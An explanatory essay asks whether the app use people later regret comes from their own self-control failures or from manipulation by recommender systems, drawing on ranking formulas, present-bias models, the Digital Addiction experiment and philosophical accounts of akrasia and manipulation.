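# Self-control failure or manipulation: explaining engagement that users disown

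## What does it mean for users to disown their own engagement?

People often spend time on video apps, social media feeds and chatbots and later say they did not want to. For example, a user opens a video app at 11 pm intending to watch for ten minutes, but watches for seventy and regrets it. One explanation is an ordinary failure of self-control, the kind people have long had with drink, cigarettes and television. The other is manipulation, in which a company runs a system that exploits a weakness in her. Both can be true of the same evening, but they differ on who ought to change.

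### How the app picks the next video

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders what a user sees next. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together the usual design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. First, automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules. A small model then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. A larger model scores each of those, and a final step reorders the list so that, for instance, one creator does not fill the top.

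The scoring step matters most for the 11 pm user. Models that engineers have trained on past behaviour predict how likely she is to like, comment on or share each item, and how long she will look at it (the "dwell time"). The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, quotes a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues, in which Pr means "the probability of":

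Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

As an invented example, suppose the app counts dwell time in minutes and has two candidates for 11:10 pm, neither of which incurs a penalty. One is a lecture, with a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 3% of a share, and half a minute of expected viewing. It scores 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.3 + 2 = 2.56. The other is a clip of a near-miss on a motorway, with chances of 5%, 1% and 1%, and one minute of expected viewing. It scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.1 + 4 = 4.18. The app shows the clip first, although she is four times as likely to like the lecture.

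Platforms rarely publish the weights they use, but X released its own on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link, −43.2 for pressing "Not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, describes the positive values a little loosely as points per action. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have any effect. X may have changed the values since.

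As Thorburn and colleagues stress, no real platform optimises for engagement alone, and a user's disapproval can lower an item's score. But disapproval is applied one item at a time. None of the weights that Antipov lists represents a user's judgement that a video is good but that they should be asleep.

### Engagement, endorsement and revealed preference

Engagement is behaviour that a platform can record, such as clicks, watch time and session length. Endorsement is a user's considered approval of their past, present or future use of time. Disowned engagement is engagement that the user does not endorse, and "the gap" is the difference between what a user does and what they endorse.

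A platform that ranks by engagement can ignore the gap if it accepts revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. Taken strictly, it implies that a woman who watches for seventy minutes wanted to watch for seventy minutes, even if she later says she didn't.

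The economist Amartya Sen criticized this inference in the 1970s, and Brown applies the criticism to feeds. Someone who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Likewise, a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos and want more. He may also think they are all a waste of time but have had his eye caught by this one, or have watched it out of hatred, or not have been watching at all because his spouse was talking to him. The twelve seconds would be the same in each case. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a reason to expect systematic bias as well as noise, which is that signals collected in bulk over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

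One response is to model the user as having two sets of preferences. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) gives each user one utility function for their true preferences and another for what they choose. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Considered preferences are a more demanding standard than endorsement, because people often lack one or more of these, whereas the 11 pm user only has to report that she disapproves.

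Her report is also imperfect evidence, because people misdescribe their own preferences and the wording of a question can change their answers. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) concedes that it is easy to criticise engagement as a measure but hard to find a good replacement.

### Before, during and after

The user can disagree with her seventy minutes of engagement before, during or after the session. At 11 pm, she plans to stop at 11:10. At 11:40, phone in hand, she may think she ought to stop. The next morning, she may wish she had stopped.

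A user who disagrees with her own watching at 11:40 shows what philosophers call akrasia, which is acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgment. Her better judgment is her overall verdict on the options, which need not be wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's three conditions: the agent acts intentionally, believes an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. So the user is akratic if she keeps watching on purpose, believes she could put the phone down, and thinks sleep would be better overall.

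On a video app, the first condition is the one in doubt. Brown points out that when a flashy video catches someone's eye for a few seconds, that person has hardly decided to watch it. If each clip starts by itself, the user may have spent part of the seventy minutes watching without choosing to, and that part would not be akratic.

Some philosophers, including Socrates in Plato's *Protagoras*, have denied that akrasia ever happens. In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare argued that a person who seems akratic either cannot act otherwise or does not really hold the judgment they act against, and is only repeating what other people would say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with J. L. Austin's example of a diner who takes two portions of a shared ice cream against his principles, without losing control for a moment. Austin wrote that people yield to temptation "with calm and even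 with finesse". Hare's view looks wrong as a general theory, but either of his alternatives could be true of the 11 pm user. She may be closer to compulsion than to weakness. Or she may not mean it when she says "I really should be asleep", in which case there is no gap between her judgment and her behavior to explain.

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Richard Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up an earlier resolution under pressure from the desires it was meant to defeat. Resolutions are intentions that people form partly to hold off temptations they expect to feel. A man who finds every argument for giving up meat convincing, but eats it anyway and has never intended to stop, is akratic but not weak-willed. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop, he is both. Someone who resolves out of curiosity to go without water for two days, and drinks after one, is not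 weak-willed, because it was reasonable to give up that resolution.

On this account, the user's ten-minute limit counts only if she had resolved to stop then. If she only expected to watch for ten minutes and watched for longer, she made a bad forecast.

Holton also notes that temptation can change the user's judgment. At 11:10 she may decide that a hard week has earned her another hour. She is then weak-willed without being akratic, since she does what she now thinks best. According to a review of his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks ordinary temptation typically works this way, while addictive behaviour often involves both weakness of will and akrasia. If he is right, many users would sincerely say yes if an app asked them mid-session whether they wished to continue, then take it back in the morning.

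Everyday usage does not settle which definition is correct. Holton and May (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments on how people apply the term "weakness of will" and concluded that it covers a loose cluster of cases that neither definition captures alone.

The three judgments can come apart in most combinations:

| Version of the evening | Plan to stop at 11:10 | Akrasia at 11:40 | Regret next day |
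|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks "I should stop" and keeps watching | Broken | Yes | Yes |
| She persuades herself that she has earned it | Broken | No | Yes |
| She set no limit, but comes to think she should sleep | None | Yes | Yes |
| She set no limit, enjoys it, then learns of a 6 am start | None | No | Yes |
| She watches against her judgment and is later glad of what she learned | Broken | Yes | No |
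| A friend sends a film she has wanted to see for years | Dropped for good reason | No | No |

All six leave the same seventy minutes in the platform's records.

Researchers who study regret therefore have to choose when to ask about it. As participants opened each app, *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) asked what they meant to do, but it waited until 8 pm to ask about regret. Regret involves comparing what you did with what you might have done, and the researchers thought people needed time for that.

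*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) instead asked people to compare the time they had spent with the time they had intended to spend, on a seven-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Their answers depend on remembering what they intended, and regret may already have distorted that memory. People reported more regret after night-time sessions, even after allowing for session length, though the estimate is imprecise (0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.578). The median social media session lasted 94 seconds, so a seventy-minute session is far from typical.

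### Wanting to want something else

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account concerns desires, whereas akrasia concerns a judgment about what is best. Course notes from Pomona College define a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as watch another video, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor might want to feel a patient's craving for a drug to understand it, without wanting to act on it.

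Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, wants not to want it, and takes it. He can say that the force moving him is not his own. A "wanton" addict takes the drug and has no view about which of his desires should prevail. A willing addict is delighted with his craving.

Frankfurt's three addicts have counterparts among people watching videos at 11 pm. One user wishes she would not act on her desire to watch the next video, another has never thought about it, and a third likes being someone who stays up watching. Only the first disowns her engagement in Frankfurt's sense. Brown argues that current recommenders fail people because they rank by signals that correlate poorly with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Philosophers dispute whether such desires deserve the authority that Frankfurt gives them.

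### Two explanations of the same seventy minutes

Self-control failure can explain disowned engagement without anyone manipulating the user. Holton describes a smoker who wants to quit but reasons that no single cigarette will do much harm and that each will give great pleasure. He reasons this way about every cigarette, so he never quits. Similarly, a user who spends an extra hour watching three-minute videos makes twenty small choices, though she would have turned down the full hour at the start. Economists call the underlying tendency present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate benefits and drawbacks.

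On this view, the app only has to be good and close at hand. People also behave as if they recognise the problem in themselves. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, most participants set binding screen-time limits on their own phones, even without being paid to.

If the engagement is only a failure of self-control, the user is the one who should change. She can make firmer resolutions, set a limit or leave the phone in another room, and the company owes her at most the tools to do so. Making the feed duller would make it worse for everyone who watches gladly.

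Those who see manipulation in the same twenty choices point out that somebody arranged them. Philosophers define manipulation in different ways. In Brown's summary, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum understand it as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. One of their examples is a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "anxious" or "useless".

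The argument is strongest when the temptation adapts. Unlike a cake in the fridge, a ranking model gets better with every session at predicting which clip will keep people like her watching at 11:40. Dwell time carries a positive weight, so the videos she cannot stop watching when tired rise in the ranking, without any engineer having to intend it. She cannot see how the system selects them, which makes it hard to plan against, and the company may earn money from the extra minutes. On this view, the company should change what it optimises and how the app presents the next video, and regulators have a reason to insist that it does.

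The manipulation explanation depends on the self-control explanation, because a company can't exploit a weakness the user doesn't have. The company may therefore still be manipulating a user who is shown to be weak-willed. But even if it gains from her weakness, a plainer feed might not have led her to stop at ten past eleven.

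## How does ordinary self-control failure produce the gap, and how much use does it explain?

People give in to media more often than to other temptations they try to resist. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which participants looked back over their days and reported whether they had managed to resist temptations. They failed about 30% of the time with smoking and with alcohol, 35% with shopping, and 76% with media. The media included television, so at least some of these failures happen without a personalised feed.

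Economists mostly explain self-control failures with present bias. Their formula for present bias has no term for a company or an app, and it shows how a user can disown an evening of watching without having misjudged anything.

### A video that is only worth watching at night

Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a set of lecture slides, traces the formula to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997. It gives the value of a course of action as a person judges it at time t:

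U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ × u(t+1) + δ² × u(t+2) + δ³ × u(t+3) + …]

Each u measures how good or bad a period is for her. Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks the future by the same proportion for each period of delay. Beta (β) shrinks everything except the present by one further factor. If β is 1, only ordinary impatience remains, so she never reverses a plan just because its date has arrived, but she may if β is below 1. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off.

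Suppose that the 11 pm user has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, and that one more video would give her 6 units of pleasure tonight and 10 units of tiredness tomorrow. That morning, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future, so β halves both, and the video is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. She plans not to watch it. At 11:40 pm, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while β still halves the tiredness. The video is now worth 6 − 5 = +1, so she watches it, even though she has learned nothing new about the pleasure or the tiredness since the morning.

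Now suppose she has an early start, so the tiredness will be worth −14 to her. At night it feels like −7. If the next video is worth 6 to her, watching it comes to 6 − 7 = −1, and she stops. If it is worth 8, the total is 8 − 7 = +1, and she keeps watching. In the morning she would have valued these options at −4 and −3 and turned down both. Her β is 0.5 in every case, so whether she gives in depends on how much she values the next video as well as on her bias.

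More generally, she watches against her earlier judgment when the pleasure is more than β times the cost but less than the full cost, which here means between 7 and 14. A recommender that gets slightly better at pleasing her can therefore create disowned engagement, while one that gets much better can remove it, since in the morning she would also have approved of watching a video worth 15.

On this model, the user prefers watching at the moment she watches, so she may be weak-willed in Holton's sense, but she isn't akratic.

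### Does it help to know about the weakness?

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated people, who foresee exactly how they will break them. Only a sophisticated user has a reason to want a commitment device, such as a limit that locks the app at 11:10. In the first example above, she would give up to 2 units that morning to have the lock. A naive user with the same β would give up nothing, because she thinks she will stop anyway.

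Without a lock, a user who knows she has a self-control problem can end up worse off than one who doesn't. Suppose a user can have a treat on only one of three nights, and it will be worth 4 on the first, 6 on the second and 10 on the third. Her β is again 0.5. If she is naive, she waits on the first night because she expects to hold out for the 10, which feels like 5. On the second night she takes the 6, since the 10 still feels like 5. If she is sophisticated, she realises on the first night that she will give in on the second. Waiting would get her only the 6, which feels like 3, so she takes the 4 at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that giving in early because one expects to give in later can severely harm sophisticated people even if their bias is tiny. Someone who opens the app at nine because she knows she will be on it by eleven anyway is reasoning in a similar way.

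Most people are probably somewhere in between, aware that they have a problem but underestimating it, so they may choose restrictions that are too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John offered low-income savers an account in which they picked their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Savings rose a lot on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalty too low to keep them saving.

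### Planners, temptations and habits

An alternative to present bias is the model Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981, which splits the person into a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers, who each care only about the present. The planner can restrain a doer through willpower, for instance by making her feel guilty, which reduces her pleasure, or can impose a rule that takes the option away. The model predicts that people will want commitment devices when a rule is less of a burden than willpower. It also allows for conflict within a single moment, so it can describe a user who thinks "I should stop" while she watches.

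In a 2001 model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, a tempting option can hurt a person even if she resists it. Suppose sleep is worth 5 to a user and watching a video is worth 2, but watching also exerts a pull of 2. When she chooses, watching scores 2 + 2 = 4, less than 5, so she goes to sleep. If the pull were 4, watching would score 6 and she would give in. Resisting the pull of 2 takes away 2 and leaves her with 3, whereas she would have had the full 5 if the phone had been in another room. She would therefore pay for a lock even though she never watches the video. So a person can want a screen-time limit even when she has no disowned engagement for it to remove, which makes the wish for limits an imperfect measure of the gap.

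Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that a fully rational person could knowingly form even an addictive habit. Such a person would not need a lock to limit her use. But if she learns that scrolling will become expensive next month, she should start cutting down now to make the change easier. Habit alone doesn't create a gap between what she does and what she endorses, but it can enlarge one, because giving in each evening makes it harder to resist the next.

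### The *Digital Addiction* experiment

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment to measure these forces separately. In spring 2020 they recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't hint at the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The final sample was 1,933 people. What the study calls social media use includes web browsers as well as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube, and it took up 153 of the 333 minutes a day that the average participant spent on the phone.

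To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. They announced the bonus three weeks in advance to see whether people would prepare.

To measure self-control problems, they separately randomised 60% of participants to receive a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so nobody could loosen one mid-session by resetting it. When the time ran out, some participants could extend it immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all.

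While the payments lasted, the bonus group used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 39% reduction. Evidently, much of this use was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. They still used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 fewer in the next three weeks. Allcott and colleagues take this persistence as evidence of habit.

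Participants predicted the bonus's effect well (52 minutes a day) and expected it to partly last. Yet they hardly prepared for it, cutting their use by only about 5 minutes a day in the three weeks before the payments began. Most of that cut came in the first half of the period, when a forward-looking person would have had less reason to cut back. The cut in the second half was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes full account of their habits. People seem to know that scrolling is habit-forming but to ignore this when they scroll.

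The researchers encouraged people to set limits but did not require or pay them to. Even so, 89% of the limit group at some point set limits tight enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. Strictly applied to their earlier use, the limits would have cut it by 53 minutes a day on average. But people often extended their limits, and use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over the twelve weeks. In the last week, use was still down by 19 minutes a day. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone, so total screen time fell by much less.

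Participants also valued the tool, giving up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

The researchers showed people their recent average use and offered a reward for accurate forecasts, but the control group still underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This suggests that people are far from fully naive, at least about their average over three weeks. They may be much worse at forecasting a single night.

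### From 24 minutes to 31 percent

The experiment could not remove temptation, so Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate how much people would use the apps without it. The model replaces β with a temptation term, γ. At the moment of choice, a person acts as if an hour of use were worth γ dollars more than she valued it beforehand. γ produces similar behaviour to β and is easier to estimate for a single kind of product.

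They estimated γ, the temptation in dollars per hour, by comparing the two treatments. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so at the same rate, a reduction of a full hour would take a price of $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If they removed all the temptation and did nothing else, the temptation was equivalent to 2.68 × 24.3 / 60 = $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would reduce use to the amount people would choose for themselves in advance. By the same method, the forecasting error of 6 minutes implies that people underestimate their temptation by about a quarter.

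Habit then roughly doubles the effect. In the model, each minute of daily use sustains about half a minute more in the long run, an estimate based on how the bonus's effect faded (56 minutes, then 19, then 12). Removing 24 minutes therefore weakens the habit enough to remove another 12, then another 6, and so on, for a total of about 48 minutes, or 31% of the 153 minutes people started with.

So about half of the 31% comes from a long-run habit effect that the experiment was too short to observe. There is also some evidence against this effect, because the model predicts that the limits' effect would grow over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits. The limits removed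 16%, and the 31% is an extrapolation that depends on habits weakening under limits as they did under payments.

Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People often extended their limits, so the limits can't have removed all temptation. When the researchers estimated temptation in other ways, for example from what people would pay for the bonus, they got values between about $1 and $3 an hour. Weighting the sample to resemble the US population also raised the estimate. But the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

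People also differ widely from the average, and many users have little or no gap to explain. In their policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the original survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount.

The estimated harm is modest, at $4.62 per person every three weeks, because people value the extra minutes about as much as what they would otherwise have done. The brief scales this up to about $20 billion a year for the United States. It adds that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it.

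Allcott and colleagues still hold that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for about a third of use among their participants. They warn that the data come from adults in the first months of the pandemic, and that short-form video has since spread across the platforms. Their model also leaves out how one person's use affects another's. Some users would prefer that a platform did not exist, but stay on it because leaving would cut them off from their friends. These users may disown their engagement without having a self-control problem, and limits on their own phones would not solve their problem.

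### Does setting a limit show that someone has a self-control problem?

Companies sell few commitment devices, although we would expect them to be common if many people were tempted and knew it. This puzzle was the subject of a lecture by Laibson (2018), *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*. The registered plan for the experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2020) quotes his remark that, leaving out devices created by behavioural economists, "the list is small". Screen-time tools are among the few exceptions, but only 5% of the people in that experiment were using an app to limit their phone use when it began. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2025) gave players of an online game voluntary limits, and about 25% used them.

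The 89% figure looks suspiciously high compared with these. At the start of the *Digital Addiction* study, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps. Perhaps the researchers' tool was better than the ones on the market, or people had never got round to looking for one. But some participants may have set limits because a survey had just encouraged them to.

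In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the usual reason for taking it is to push oneself to exercise. Forty-nine percent took it. The researchers also offered $80 only if people visited *fewer* than 12 times. Around 30% took that, including nearly half of those who had taken the first conditional offer. A self-control problem can't explain why anyone would take both.

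Carrera and colleagues favour the explanation that some people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them, while others like to say yes or feel they should. Random mistakes do not cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. For example, if 5% of people really want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistakes, about 14% will take it.

Take-up of the 'more visits' contracts fell by 8 percentage points when the researchers showed members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits. The usual interpretation would suggest that greater awareness increases take-up. The fall makes sense if the future is uncertain, because someone who knows she is likely to miss the target should expect to lose the money.

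The gym members still had a serious present bias, and they were partly aware of it. Carrera and colleagues measured this separately, using what people would pay for a reward per visit. Someone who expects to go 8 times and doesn't want to change her behaviour should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she values it at more than that, she is willing to pay for an incentive to go more often. On average, members did value it at more, and the researchers estimated a β of 0.55, while the members acted as if they believed theirs was 0.84. But willingness to sign a contract was a poor indicator of who had the bias.

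Allcott and colleagues reply that the criticism applies less to screen-time limits. Their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for twelve weeks, whereas the gym members made a one-off choice about an unfamiliar contract. People who set tighter limits also tended to score higher on the survey measure of addiction and to value the bonus more. When Allcott and colleagues used the method Carrera and colleagues prefer, with the bonus as the reward, they found even larger self-control problems.

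This is a good reply, and it helps that the 31% is based on the minutes the limits removed rather than the number of people who set them. A participant who set a limit to be polite and then extended it every evening would add to the 89% but hardly at all to the 31%. Some doubt remains because people might also have obeyed their limits to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues did not offer a tool for committing to *more* time on the apps, which would have shown how many people accept any restriction a researcher suggests.

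### Newer experiments and rival explanations

Some of the best support for temptation comes from very short delays. The app *One Sec* makes people wait briefly when they open another app, then lets them change their minds. According to *Before You Scroll Again*, it cut actual openings by 57% over six weeks in a field experiment with 280 participants. If people had wanted to open the app, a wait of a few seconds should not have deterred so many of them. The result fits a β that applies only to the next few moments. It also fits people opening apps by reflex, in which case the pause works by making them notice what they are doing.

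Experiments with weaker tools have had mixed results. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports a three-week trial with 70 iPhone users, half of whom saw a full-screen reminder when they passed a limit they had set. Those who saw the reminder spent less time on their most problematic app, but their scores for problematic social media use did not improve significantly. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, about half of the people with limits said they overrode them around half the time. Lukoff and colleagues describe earlier research on a tool called HabitLab, whose users tended to start with demanding restrictions and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to go back. Partly naive people would behave this way, but so would people who discovered that their first limits were unreasonable.

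Researchers can measure the gap without offering anyone a limit. In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) interrupted 37 Android users up to 16 times a day to ask, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether they should stop or continue using their phones. They then recorded how much longer each session lasted. Over 5,772 sessions, the difference between intention and behaviour varied with the time of day and the app in use, among other things. This method comes closer than a retrospective survey to observing akrasia as it happens. But the study can't show how common the problem is, because Zheng and Choe recruited people who wanted to cut down and excluded five who almost always answered "continue".

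People also want to change more than the amount of time they spend. In a survey of 606 American YouTube users by Lukoff and colleagues, about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. Only about a third of their goals were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as fewer comedy videos and more educational ones. A study that measures only time will miss a user who is happy to spend an hour on YouTube but regrets what she watched.

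Present bias is not the only possible explanation for broken plans. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (2020) proposes that people are too optimistic about how many demands they will face later. Its experiments rule out present bias as the only cause of inconsistent choices, and this optimism would also explain low demand for commitment, since an optimist sees no need for it. People may also lose track of time. If the 11 pm user believes at 11:40 that it is still 11:15, showing her the time would help more than locking her out. Lee (2026), in *The Price and Quantity of Time in Digital Consumption*, registered a trial in July 2026 that tests whether people overuse their phones because they misperceive how long they have spent on them, or because they don't think about what that time would be worth if spent on something else.

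### The estimate takes the apps as they were

Allcott and colleagues randomised payments and limits but did not change the ranking, autoplay or notifications, so their estimate of temptation combines users' weak self-control with the effect of whatever the apps showed them in 2020. The worked example shows why the two are hard to separate. A user whose β is 0.5 weighs a later loss of 14 as 7, so she watches a video worth 8 and resists one worth 6. A user whose β is 0.4 weighs the same loss as 5.6, so she watches both. Someone who sees only that a user kept watching can't tell whether she has weaker self-control or a better recommender.

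The experiment does suggest that the product matters. The average participant wanted to reduce Facebook use by 22%, leave email, news and maps unchanged, and spend slightly more time on music and podcasts. People with the same general capacity for self-control were therefore having trouble with some apps but not others. This doesn't show whether the cause was Facebook's design, its subject matter or the presence of their friends. To find out, researchers have to change the feed while keeping the users the same.

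Either a plainer feed or more self-control might have prevented the same hour of watching, so design could explain more than 69% of use even if self-control failure explains 31%.

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase the time people spend. If people could choose in advance, they would choose not to have an addictive feature, even though they use it when it is there, whereas a merely engaging feature would make them want to allow themselves more time. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the distinction.

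## When does using a person's weakness count as manipulation?

A company doesn't necessarily manipulate the 11 pm user when present bias keeps her watching. Bakers sell cakes to people on diets, and few would call that manipulation. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Wearing a good suit to a job interview also fits that description, so the definition needs another condition, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

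Three features of a video app are useful for testing their answers. Autoplay starts the next video after a few seconds unless the user stops it. A feed ranked by predicted watch time starts with the videos she is likely to watch longest. The app may also send a notification at 11:40 pm because her resolve is weakest then.

### Secrecy, trickery, pressure and weakness

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. A patient whose surgeon picks the wording to steer her is unlikely to notice, so she can't resist. The main counterexample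 is nagging. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why, but most people would still call it manipulation.

A second account treats manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defined it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Iago fits this definition because he fills Othello with false beliefs and unfounded jealousy. But a case in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* fits less well. A husband, Mark, tells his wife to eat his terrible cooking or he will hurt himself. If he means it, she has no false belief, and her alarm is appropriate.

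Mark's threat fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. The standard example, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. This account doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello without needing to pressure him, and most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

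In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas by defining manipulation as an attempt to influence someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Pressure counts only if it targets such a weakness. This is close to the usual complaint about apps, but Rudinow's main example fits the definition awkwardly. In Noggle's (2021) retelling in *Manipulation in Politics*, a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man called Smith, who then climbs a water tower so that the police will bring him back. Smith deceives the police, but the admitting officer knows what he is doing and admits him anyway because the rules require it, and following the rules is hardly a weakness.

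Deception isn't always manipulation either. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, imagines a grumpy man who falsely tells a passer-by that he doesn't know the way to the market, to avoid a conversation. This lie doesn't manipulate anyone. Rudinow's account, which joins deception and playing on a weakness with "or", also leaves it unclear why the two should be forms of the same thing.

### Noggle's mistake account

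Robert Noggle later argued that manipulative trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. A person who falls for a trick adopts a faulty mental state, such as a false belief. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically (against their own better judgment), which is also a mistake. His book *Manipulation* (2025) extends this into a theory of all ordinary manipulation.

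Pressure might count as manipulation only when it makes someone act akratically, against their own judgment about what they should do. Suppose a child nags her father for an ice cream. If he thinks he should refuse, even taking the noise into account, but gives in anyway, he has acted akratically, and on this account the child has manipulated him. If he instead decides that peace and quiet is a good enough reason to buy the ice cream, he makes no mistake, and the child has only made refusing more unpleasant.

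If Noggle is right, a company can manipulate someone through akrasia, so showing that the 11 pm user watched against her better judgment supports the case against the company. It isn't enough on its own, because Noggle's claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that manipulative pressure operates "when and because" the target chooses akratically. The "because" distinguishes the baker, who would sell most of the same cakes if nobody ever acted against their better judgment. But a company that sends a notification at 11:40 because that is when the user's resolve is weakest would have no reason to choose that time if her resolve never varied.

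The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether the link to akrasia will prove convincing, and refers readers to Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book. One of Klenk's examples against the trickery account shows a possible problem with the link. Taylor hates drinking, but he lives cheaply in a fraternity house in an expensive city and feels he must drink to keep his place. If he sensibly judges that the room is worth it, he isn't akratic, even though peer pressure is one of the most familiar kinds of manipulation. Noggle could say that Taylor has merely accepted a bad bargain, but he would then have to say the same about many other cases that people ordinarily call manipulation.

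Cohen also argues that a person can be manipulated without making any mistake. In one of his examples, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop. The father's hand is now in his pocket, his children are watching, and the luxury in front of him contrasts with the beggar's need. He gives money, as the beggar planned, but he acts on his own values and has nothing to regret.

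This is a good counterexample to the claim that all manipulation involves a mistake, but it doesn't show that getting people to act akratically (against their own better judgment) is innocent. Cohen accepts that causing akrasia makes people fall short of a relatively clear standard of rationality, though he considers such clear cases exceptional. Some engagement that users disown is akratic in this way.

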